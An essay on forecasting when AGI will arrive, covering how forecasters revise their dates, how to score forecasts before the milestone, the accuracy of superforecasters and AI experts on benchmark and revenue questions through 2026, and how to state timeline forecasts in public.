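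The argument shows that a rational forecaster could have made these errors, but not that the real forecasters were rational. Farmer and colleagues searched for the starting beliefs that best reproduced the errors, and then judged those beliefs reasonable. The same pattern could arise in AI forecasts. Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was nearer 200%. Someone who started from her figure and raised it cautiously as the data came in would have moved their date earlier many times in a row. They would fail the Nordhaus test, though their only mistake was the starting estimate. AI forecasters also get far less feedback than interest-rate forecasters, because AGI arrives at most once.

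### Extrapolating the crowd

If revisions come in runs, people may be tempted to extrapolate them. In *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Leong (March 2023) noted how close the platform's dates had become. Around then, a forum user fitted a straight line to the Metaculus date for general AI and found that it was moving 5.5 years earlier each year. If that trend continued, the predicted date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025.

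The answer depends almost entirely on which forecasts are included. With only forecasts from 2022 onwards, the predicted date fell by 16 years per calendar year and the crossing moved to Halloween 2023. Others pointed out that the predicted date had drifted later throughout 2021, and that the fall could equally be one steep revision in early 2022 followed by a fairly flat stretch.

The larger problem is that an efficient crowd's forecast has no trend to extrapolate. If its members expected to move their date 5.5 years earlier over the next year, they would already name a date close to the new one. The only change they should expect in their median is a slight move later as time passes without AI arriving. The past fall could be a series of surprises that happened to go in the same direction, which would give no reason to expect another. Someone who extrapolates the fall assumes that the crowd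 is inefficient and will stay equally inefficient for two and a half years. Nordhaus's results make a weaker prediction reasonable, that the next revision is somewhat more likely than not to go in the same direction as the last.

The crowd's median stopped falling within months of the extrapolation. In January 2026 it was November 2033, close to the date Leong had reported in 2023, which was then ten years away. The question was still open after both Halloween 2023 and 9 October 2025.

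### Was the 2025 swing news or mood?

Forecasters who moved their timelines later in 2025 and earlier in 2026 may have been responding to evidence or to each other's moods. Carlsmith uses his own mistakes to show how to tell the difference. He had expected chatbots to improve quickly, yet he felt a jolt of worry when he used the new ones. Nothing he saw contradicted his expectations, so he thinks his gut was catching up with what he already believed. An observation should move a forecast only as far as it was surprising given the earlier forecast.

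By that standard, part of the 2025 swing was a response to new information. Nobody had known whether the reasoning models' skills would carry over to messier work. A senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that his timeline lengthened when he learned that they mostly didn't, because this closed off one path to very fast progress. Ord also estimated that the new kind of training might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the older method of predicting the next word.

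80,000 Hours describes several of the other reasons as worries that people had always had and that became more prominent in late 2025. For example, AI systems don't keep learning on the job as a new employee does, and AI companies need much more than software engineering. Forecasters could have given these points the same weight in January 2025. Meanwhile, the measured progress of the best models stayed on the faster trend of 2024. A group of forecasters with short timelines predicted 2025 benchmark scores about correctly on average, and underestimated the leading AI companies' annual revenue, which reached $30 billion instead of the $16 billion they had guessed. Progress was only about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, so the year did disappoint the most aggressive forecasters.

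AI Futures also moved its dates later because it corrected an error in its model. According to 80,000 Hours, the first model had left out the fact that improvements get harder to find as research goes on, and including it added one to two years.

In February 2026 80,000 Hours added an update on the reversal. Anthropic and OpenAI had released much stronger coding models on the same day, and programmers were reporting that their work had changed. The organisation thought the mood had overshot in 2025 and was probably overshooting again in the other direction, and it doubted that anyone knew whether progress had really sped up. Epoch AI had also weakened one of the technical arguments for later dates, noting that Ord's estimate relied on little data from early models and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. METR later found that Anthropic's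 models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which suggests that the shift to earlier dates was mostly a response to real change, even if some forecasters moved before they had good evidence for it.

Augenblick and Rabin's measure, which adds up the squared changes in a probability, gives a rough check on the size of the swing. In the mid-2026 Metaculus forecast, each year after the median holds about four percentage points of probability. If the earlier forecasts were about as wide, the chance of general AI by November 2033 went from about 60% in January 2025 to 50% a year later and 62% in mid-2026. The total movement is about 0.024, a tenth of what a rational forecaster starting at 60% should expect before the question resolves. The underlying change of opinion was therefore modest, even though the median moved by more than two years and then back by three.

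Kokotajlo's forecasts are narrower, so the same kind of swing means more. His chance of AGI by the end of 2027 was at least 50% in January 2025, perhaps 15% in early 2026 and, if he was near the middle of the range he published with his co-authors, around 50% in November 2026. That is a movement of about 0.25 in 22 months, as much as someone starting at 50% should expect by the time the question closes. By Carlsmith's rule, a rational forecaster would make a swing that large at most 18% of the time. Changes in his milestone and the new assumption that nobody slows down exaggerate the movement. He could also name specific evidence for the last move, which people who merely follow the mood usually can't.

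A forecaster who worried too much about such numbers would do worse. In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. These estimates imply only an 8% risk if such AI is built. He soon realised that he would be far more frightened than that when he saw it, so he more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule he should have given that change less than a 50% chance in advance, but he thinks it better to admit a mistake than to keep a new estimate close to an old one. A forecaster who instead spreads the correction over several years will have a smoother record, but their forecasts will be worse during those years.

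## Scoring forecasters before the milestone arrives

Someone can revise a forecast sensibly for years and still be decades wrong about the date. To judge whose dates deserve trust, we have to compare forecasts with events. Before AGI arrives, we can use two kinds of evidence: the years that have passed without it, and forecasts of nearer events whose outcomes are already known.

### The score for a year in which nothing happens

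A simple way to score a forecast is to take the probability it gave to what actually happened. If t years have passed without the milestone, that probability is S(t), the chance the forecaster gave that the milestone would take more than t years.

Suppose two forecasters both assume a constant hazard rate, one with a median wait of 5 years and the other with a median wait of 40. After five years without arrival, the first scores 0.50 and the second scores 2^(−5/40), or 0.92, a ratio of only 1.8. A listener who trusted them equally at the start should now give the second a 65% chance of being right and the first 35%.

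| Years without arrival | Score with a 5-year median | Score with a 40-year median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 11 |

Although these two forecasters' medians differ by a factor of eight, the likelihood ratio between them takes 19 years without the milestone to reach ten. If their medians were 10 and 20 years, it would take 66 years.

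Until the milestone arrives, forecasters who predict later dates always do better on this score. Someone who says AGI is impossible scores 1.00 every year until it arrives, and then zero. If AGI arrives during the fifth year, the forecaster with the 5-year median gave that year a 7.4% chance and the one with the 40-year median gave it 1.6%, so the first scores 4.6 times as high. Statisticians usually take the logarithm of the score. Forecasters get the best average logarithmic score by stating the probabilities they believe, but the average has to include the futures in which AGI arrives.

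Forecasters who count down are harder to test early than those who assume a constant rate, but easier to test later. Suppose someone has a 5-year median and a hazard rate that rises in proportion to time. After two years without AGI they score 0.90, close to the 0.97 of the person with the 40-year median. After ten years they score 0.06, compared with 0.84 for that person and 0.25 for someone with the same 5-year median but a constant rate. Forecasters who publish a new forecast each January can multiply the probabilities they gave to each coming year passing without AGI, which gives them credit for sensible revisions.

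A milestone's failure to arrive can be weak evidence about which forecasters were better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and arguing about them in teams. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%. If Bostrom hasn't affirmed it by then, the superforecasters will have given the actual outcome a probability of 0.99 and the experts 0.91, so eight years of waiting will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09. If he has, the result will favor the experts by a factor of nine.

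### The 2022 tournament's nearer questions

The same people also forecast events whose outcomes are now known. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
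| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times that of the superforecasters'. For the two forecasters with medians of 5 and 40 years, it would take 34 years without the milestone to produce a ratio that large.

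That comparison overstates the evidence from the benchmark questions because they aren't independent. Large language models improved faster than most people expected, and this affected all four results. If the four results are really one piece of evidence, the average ratio per question, about 2.8, is a fairer measure of its weight. The true weight is somewhere between 2.8 and 65, and even 2.8 is more than five uneventful years provided.

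The experts also expected "advanced AI" earlier. Hadshar reports a median date of 2046 among the experts and 2060 among the superforecasters for a system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. In this small sample, the group with earlier dates made better short-term forecasts about AI.

Over all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Climate technology experts did worse than superforecasters on questions in their own field. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts may expect a lot from the technology they work on. This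 would have made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less accurate, even if neither group knew more than the superforecasters about the pace of progress.

Individuals in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The institute found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risks, so we can't yet use short-term accuracy to decide whose view of the far future to believe.

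### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Another group, whose dates were much earlier than the tournament's, did better. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the starting level below includes o3's score where it had already raised the best score.

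| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
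| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were close, except for Cybench, but the revenue forecast was off by nearly a factor of two. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure, since revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19 billion, and it grew 4.8-fold.

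People who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The forecasts of those who expected it later were very slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance.

In August 2025 Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel, where he was more bullish than most. In October 2026 Todd went back over his own forecasts and those of others:

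| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

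Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends, but progress stayed on the fast one. He also underestimated how much steady progress raises a percentage score. The same amount of progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% takes it from 10% to 20%, but he had expected something closer to 12%.

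Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main exception. They were only a little too optimistic, since what they predicted would take six months took six to 18. Todd probably erred in the same direction once, when he forecast that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026.

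*AI 2027* underestimated AI company revenue, even though Lifland and Kokotajlo found its overall pace faster than reality. Its scenario gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### Time horizons: beaten in three weeks

LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best measured figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

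That result had passed the public's forecast more than seven months early. The other two could be right only if the record rose by less than half an hour between May and December, while companies kept releasing stronger models. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

The forecasters seem to have extrapolated the wrong trend. Their forecasts of 3.4 or 3.5 hours by December, up from 1.5, imply a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run rate. With the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo had adopted that April, the forecast would have been 6.4 hours.

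Ajeya Cotra, whose *Biological Anchors* forecast had also assumed too slow a rate, made a similar mistake in January 2026. She predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon would rise from five hours to about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

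Her post also shows why such scores can be imprecise. METR has few very long tasks in its test set, and the best models now complete nearly all of the set, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the fast rate. The direction of the error is clear, but METR's measurements are no longer precise enough to show how large it was.

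### The open mathematics problem that came 28 years early

The biggest miss was in mathematics. The median respondent to AI Impacts' late-2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of these seven problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October, Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

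The respondents had expected to wait 30 years for a solution, but it came in 21 months. A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard rate and a median of 30 years would have put the chance of a solution that soon at 4%. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%, and calls his estimate woefully off.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Assuming a constant hazard rate, this implies a median date of around 2037, seventeen years earlier than the survey's but still more than a decade late. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

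Todd had expected a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and discovering something new. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects responses from mathematicians, which suggest that many of them had also overestimated the gap. Tim Santens had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems relied on a technique he had used himself, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, and he called the solutions deeply creative. Much of mathematicians' work consists of applying known methods where nobody had thought to use them, but doing this doesn't show that AI can invent a wholly new method.

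### Should beaten benchmark forecasts bring the AGI date forward?

The case for moving the date earlier depends on three premises:

1. AI has reached high benchmark scores sooner than forecasters expected.
2. Forecasters dated AGI using the same beliefs about the speed of progress that made their benchmark forecasts too slow.
3. The abilities that raise benchmark scores are the ones that AGI needs.

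If all three hold, these forecasters should name an earlier date for AGI.

The record mostly supports the claim that AI beat expectations in the 2022 tournament, the LEAP forecasts and the 2024 survey. But the 421 people in the AI Digest survey forecast about the right scores on three of five benchmarks and too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. They already expected fast progress, so the 2025 scores gave them little reason to change their dates.

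Some people's AGI dates rest on the same beliefs as their near-term forecasts, and others' don't. Epoch AI found that people with earlier HLMI dates also tended to make higher benchmark forecasts, which suggests that the two often share a basis. But the connection can be loose. In LEAP, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but expected AGI in 2050. If AI reaches the 6 hours Todd expects at the end of 2026, and that length doubles every four months, it would reach eight hours around February 2027.

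Treat those two medians as the views of one person. There are three consistent ways for that person to respond:

| What the expert believes about the twenty years after eight-hour tasks | New AGI date |
|---|---|
| Something else takes up a fixed twenty years after AI can do these tasks | 2047 |
| The same kind of progress fills them, and it is running about five times as fast as expected | 2031 |
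| AGI's date never depended on software tasks | 2050 |

The middle row assumes that because one wait was about ten months instead of four years, everything else will speed up equally. That is an extreme reading of one benchmark, but it shows why a single result can move one person's date by three years and another's by nearly twenty. The superforecasters, who had missed by the most in 2022, appear to have changed their forecasts. Their date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts' in that tournament, while their AGI date in LEAP is three years earlier than the experts'. The milestones and many of the people differ, so this is only suggestive.

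Forecasters disagree most deeply about whether benchmarks test what AGI needs. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, argues that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, the crucial difference between him and Eli Lifland is how much each thinks benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. Erdil could therefore predict the same FrontierMath score as Lifland, be right, and have no reason to change his AGI date.

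There is good evidence for his side. RE-Bench is meant to track the automation of AI research, but its tasks are tidy, give quick feedback and don't involve millions of lines of existing code. Companies also try to score well on well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI mentions people whose job is to raise the score on SWE-bench Verified. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts how the gains of 2025's reasoning models mostly didn't carry over to messier work, which also fits his view. By that argument, even solving a Millennium problem is less surprising than it looks, because mathematics gives unusually clear feedback on whether an answer is right.

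Naam provides the most direct evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. The time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google measure on their own employees' tasks, and the gap is growing.

Erdil's argument is hard to reconcile with AI revenue. Customers pay for AI because it is useful to them, including in messy workplaces, and revenue beat almost everyone's forecasts, even those of people who expected HLMI within five years. A 4.8-fold rise in one year would be hard to explain if AI were improving only at tests. Erdil could reply that $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world economy, so AI might still be doing a narrow set of tasks that companies value highly. That reply is fair in 2026, but each further year of growth at this rate would weaken it.

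So benchmark surprises should move forecasters by different amounts. Anyone who chose a late date because they expected slow progress in mathematics or coding no longer has that reason and should move the date substantially earlier. Someone who holds Erdil's view should move much less in response to the benchmarks and more in response to the revenue.

### Forecasts about the economy

Forecasters did better on the economy as a whole. In March 2025 Todd wrote that most of it would probably carry on much as normal for a while, and most forecasters agreed that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now. In October 2026 he judged that AI hadn't had such effects. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks its survey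 largely supports him, except possibly on revenue.

This success is weaker evidence about AGI dates than it seems. Todd, who thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, got the economy right, but so did people who expected AGI decades later. When both sides give an outcome a high probability, observing it does little to show which side is right, just as a few years without AGI are only weak evidence for a 40-year median over a 5-year one. Forecasting no change is also accurate while nothing changes, which is partly why that simple rule did so well in the 2022 tournament.

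The economy will become a better test once the two sides expect different things from it. Someone who expects AI to outperform professionals in every field by 2028 should also expect large effects on office work within a few years, unless companies adopt it very slowly or governments hold it back. Erdil's view implies much smaller effects over the same period. If both sides published probabilities now for employment among programmers or accountants in 2029, for example, one of them would lose far more points on that question than from another three years without AGI.

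## How to restate a forecast in public

Others can score a forecast only if the forecaster states it in a form they can check. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, who forecasts with Lifland and colleagues, published his view of when an Automated Coder would arrive if companies went as fast as they could. He could have stated it publicly in four ways.

| Form | Halstead's view in that form | After a year without an Automated Coder | What others can check |
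|---|---|---|---|
| Single date | January 2029 | Reads the same, though the median should be later | Whether it came by then, but not how sure he was |
| Rolling wait | In about two and a half years | Now means January 2030 | Nothing, unless they know when he said it |
| Percentiles | 10% by January 2027, 50% by January 2029, 90% by January 2050 | The first date has passed and the others need recalculating | Each probability, when its date comes |
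| Full distribution | A curve covering every year | Anyone can recalculate it | The probability he gave to whatever happened |

A single date is easy to remember and repeat, but people tend to hear it as a deadline. Halstead gave a 40% chance to dates after January 2030, so anyone who heard "2029" might call him wrong for an outcome he thought quite likely.

A rolling wait tells people how urgently to act, but unless the forecaster's hazard rate is constant, it goes stale without anyone noticing.

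Percentiles show the early end of a forecast, which matters to anyone who has to prepare. A reader of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that people round a forecast to its median and treat that as the deadline for safety work. Much of that work would need to be ready well before then.

Readers who have only three percentiles of a forecast can still misjudge the others by years. If no Automated Coder exists in January 2029, Halstead's new median would be his old 75th percentile. A reader who had only his three figures and drew a straight line between the last two would put that percentile in 2042. But Halstead also gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, having lowered his model's 70% and nearly 90% because they felt too confident. With those two extra figures, the same reader would get late 2033, about eight years earlier.

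A forecaster who wants people to know the expected time between two milestones has to state it separately, because even a full set of percentiles for each milestone isn't enough to calculate it. Greenblatt's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is about three and a half years later than his median for an earlier milestone in the automation of AI research, but he expects the step between them to take only about 1.75 years if the earlier one comes before 2035. Each step has a small chance of taking very long, and adding the steps together pushes the later median back by more than the typical gap.

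### A procedure for updating

1. **Restate the old forecast.** Copy it from the record, with its date, definition and conditions. Memory is not good enough. Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that he had begun the year at around 50% by the start of 2033, while in another note he put the same starting median at about January 2032, and warned that he had partly reconstructed it.
2. **Condition it on non-arrival.** Remove the probability it put on the months that have passed and rescale the rest. If the old forecast was too coarse to show this, make an assumption and label it.
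3. **Add the news, by name.** List what happened, which way each item pushed, and roughly how far. Include the items that pushed the other way.
4. **Compare the result with past revisions.** If the last three moves went in the same direction for the same reason, ask whether that reason will soon force a fourth, and if so make the whole move now.
5. **Publish several percentiles, the conditions and the old forecast together.** Date the statement and say when the next one is due.

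Step 3 is awkward when the evidence is private. For its report on Anthropic, METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Someone who moves a date because of a conversation with a person at an AI company can likewise disclose in a sentence that private evidence influenced the change. AI Futures did something similar in April 2026, when it said that some company researchers were telling it, in public and in private, to expect automated AI research soon, and that it put little weight on this.

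A restated forecast should also include its conditions. The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If someone gives a milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2027 on that assumption, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out, their overall chance is 40%. Readers who see only the 50% will overestimate how likely the milestone is, while those who see only the 40% may mistake concern about a slowdown for doubt about the technology.

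A conditional forecast is also harder to check. If governments do slow AI down, nobody can say whether the forecast was right, and people may argue over whether the slowdown was "substantial". Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in the same post, so they are hoping for the event that would void their forecast. They could stay accountable by also publishing how likely they think a substantial slowdown is.

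### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

On 20 August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, Redwood Research published Greenblatt's revised forecast for the full automation of AI research. He gave his old and new probabilities for the same dates, so readers can separate the effect of time from the effect of news. The middle row assumes that he had given a 3% chance to full automation happening in the months that had since passed.

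| | By the start of 2029 | By the start of 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| His view in January 2025 | 25% | 50% |
| That view after almost eight months without arrival | 22.7% | 48.5% |
| His view in August 2025 | 15% | 45% |

He did not publish a figure for those months, so the 3% is an assumption. Spreading his 25% evenly over the four years would give them about 4%, but he presumably thought the later years more likely, so 3% is reasonable.

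On that assumption, time alone lowered his probability for the years before 2029 by about two points, and news lowered it by nearly eight. For time to explain the whole fall, he would have had to put 12% on those months, almost half of what he gave to all four years. A little over half of the points that news took from the years before 2029 went to 2029–2032, and the rest went to later years. Readers couldn't learn this from the statement "Greenblatt's timelines got longer".

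He also said what new evidence he was responding to. Redwood Research's post says he had thought AI might be completing eight-hour software tasks with 50% reliability by then, and it wasn't. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the 185 days of 2024, but he expected it to double about every 170 days from then on. He thought that automating AI research by 2029 would probably require AI to handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. That would take a doubling every 96 days, and he gave it about a 25% chance. Even then, he expected it to take about two years to get from such tasks to automating research engineering.

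Because he set this out, readers could argue with it. One asked whether he was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to be cheap rather than impressive. That is a fair point about GPT-5, but a weaker objection to his update, which he based on the whole year's trend.

By April 2026 he had reversed direction. Redwood Research published his new forecast, which put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, or perhaps 26% on a strict definition under which firing every human researcher would slow progress by only about 5%. The 26% is the figure to compare with the earlier 15%. If the August forecast gave a 2% chance to automation in the months between, time alone would have cut 15% to about 13%, so new evidence roughly doubled his estimate. His reasons for the increase were several strong models in a row and large software projects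 that AI had completed almost alone. As a reason against, he listed AI's poor judgment, which was improving more slowly.

His median for the weaker milestone, at which a company would rather fire everyone working on AI research than go back to AI from 2020, was early 2031. He gave these figures before METR's November report, so his view may have changed.

His forecast for the same date went from 25% to 15% to 26% in fifteen months. The moves went in opposite directions, so they show no sign that he was slow to absorb evidence. Their squares add up to 0.02, while a rational forecaster starting at 25% should expect a total of 0.19 by the time the question closes. He warns that his numbers are unstable, and he once posted a median under the April update from AI Futures, then corrected it after thinking it over. He still gives precise figures because he suspects that rounding to the nearest 5%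 or 10% would make his guesses slightly worse.

### How newspapers misread a revision

In January 2026, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc.*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post* covered the new forecasts from the *AI 2027* team. *Inc.* wrote that an expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027" and was now changing his timeline. AI Futures replied that nobody on the team had been confident in 2027, and that the articles had mixed up statistics.

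The team had published modes, medians, and the date its model produced when every input was set to its median. That last date can differ considerably from the median of many simulations. The papers compared the old mode with newer dates of the other two kinds.

| Comparison for Kokotajlo | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
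| Old mode with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3.5 years |

Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later by any measure, so the journalists got the direction right. AI Futures accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode.

It then published a table of the forecasts in each form, and a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians going back to 2018, with original quotations for many entries. Where it found no record, it wrote "unknown". It also changed its website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default instead of Lifland's. In April it wrote "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" and announced tentative plans for quarterly updates.

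Restating forecasts on a schedule makes the record more trustworthy, because forecasters who speak only when they change their forecasts leave out the times they considered the evidence and left them unchanged. The August update, for example, reported that little had changed. But the forecast history contains only medians, so it doesn't show whether the forecasters became more or less certain. One reader asked for the full distributions over time.

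### Keeping the date or revising it

The argument for keeping a date is that a forecaster who can revise at any time can drop a bad forecast just before it fails. Someone could say 2027 for five years, switch to 2031 in December 2026, and never miss. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029, so he can't avoid a miss this way.

Forecasters who keep an old date for the sake of accountability misstate their current view. Publishing a new forecast beside the old one keeps them accountable and lets them say what they now believe, provided that people score the whole series rather than the latest entry. Greenblatt's two forecasts from 2025 are both still open. If AI research is fully automated before 2029, his January forecast, adjusted for the elapsed months, will have assigned that outcome one and a half times the probability his August forecast did. If it isn't, his August forecast will have assigned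 the actual outcome about 1.1 times the probability his adjusted January forecast did.

Some forecasters hesitate to revise a date because they fear being accused of moving the goalposts. That accusation is fair when they change the milestone, but forecasters are supposed to update the date for the same milestone when they get new evidence. If they want a better milestone, they can forecast both the old and the new one for a round, as Greenblatt did with his strict and weaker definitions.

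Any definition of a milestone leaves room for dispute. One reader asked AI Futures how anyone would know that an Automated Coder had arrived, since the definition depends on what a company would rather do. Ord's critics made a similar complaint about his "transformative" AI. He answered that a precise test, such as automating 99% of remote jobs, makes the forecast depend on how hard the last few jobs are, including some that people may reserve for humans for legal reasons. A vague milestone can therefore be closer to what matters, but a forecaster who uses one should say who will judge whether it has been reached and on what evidence. Redwood Research notes that outsiders might be slow to learn whether Anthropic's 2027 prediction came true if companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

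Mowshowitz and Tadepalli both criticized the timeline revisions of November 2026. Mowshowitz thought many people were making up for their own earlier failures to update, and Tadepalli thought people were moving too quickly on one report. Tadepalli had first written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but he withdrew much of that support on 22 November, 17 days after the report came out. Changing his mind in public so soon made him somewhat less consistent, but readers now know which parts of the argument he doubts and why.

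### Naming an early year as a warning

Ord worries that when a named year passes uneventfully, the public will dismiss everyone who named it, along with people who merely share their concerns. He expected some of this in 2027, because many people had heard of the scenario and many outlets had reported it as a precise prediction. One reader of his essay thought the team should have chosen a year between 2028 and 2030 to keep the story relevant for longer.

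One of the scenario's authors defended the choice, saying that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. He thought it fair to use the most likely year as long as it lay between about the 15th and 85th percentiles and the team was open about it. Another reader argued that people who can see a serious risk should warn others even if it is less than 50% likely to arrive that soon. A third compared the scenario to a project plan whose steps add up to four months though the planner expects six, because something unforeseen usually causes a delay.

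These are good reasons to write about an early year, but they don't justify leaving out its probability. If a forecast puts a year at the 15th percentile, there is an 85% chance that the year will end without the event having happened. Ord gives the example of a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor should prepare, and if the volcano doesn't erupt, the volcanologist would need to retract the forecast only if it had said "next year" without the probability.

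The *AI 2027* team took this risk again in November. The title of its update includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but the text gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. Anyone who quotes only the title will repeat the mistake the team spent January correcting.

### Wording for people who don't want a curve

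Many listeners have no use for a probability distribution. A reader told Ord that explaining one to most of his friends would take an hour, and that when he said "between 2030 and 2040" instead, they found it hopelessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. The reader agreed that this could work for policymakers, though less well for his friends.

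Someone else proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, much as American colleges publish the range of their students' test scores. The first reader replied that three numbers would confuse over 90% of people even more than two would.

Ord's sentence is short and conveys the uncertainty, but it is hard to check because "can't rule out" could mean 2% or 30%. A few numbers would fix that without making it much longer. Halstead, for example, could say that an Automated Coder has an even chance of arriving by the start of 2029 and a one in five chance of taking until after 2034, if nobody deliberately slows things down. A friend can follow that without doing any arithmetic, and a journalist who reads it in 2031 can still tell what he meant.
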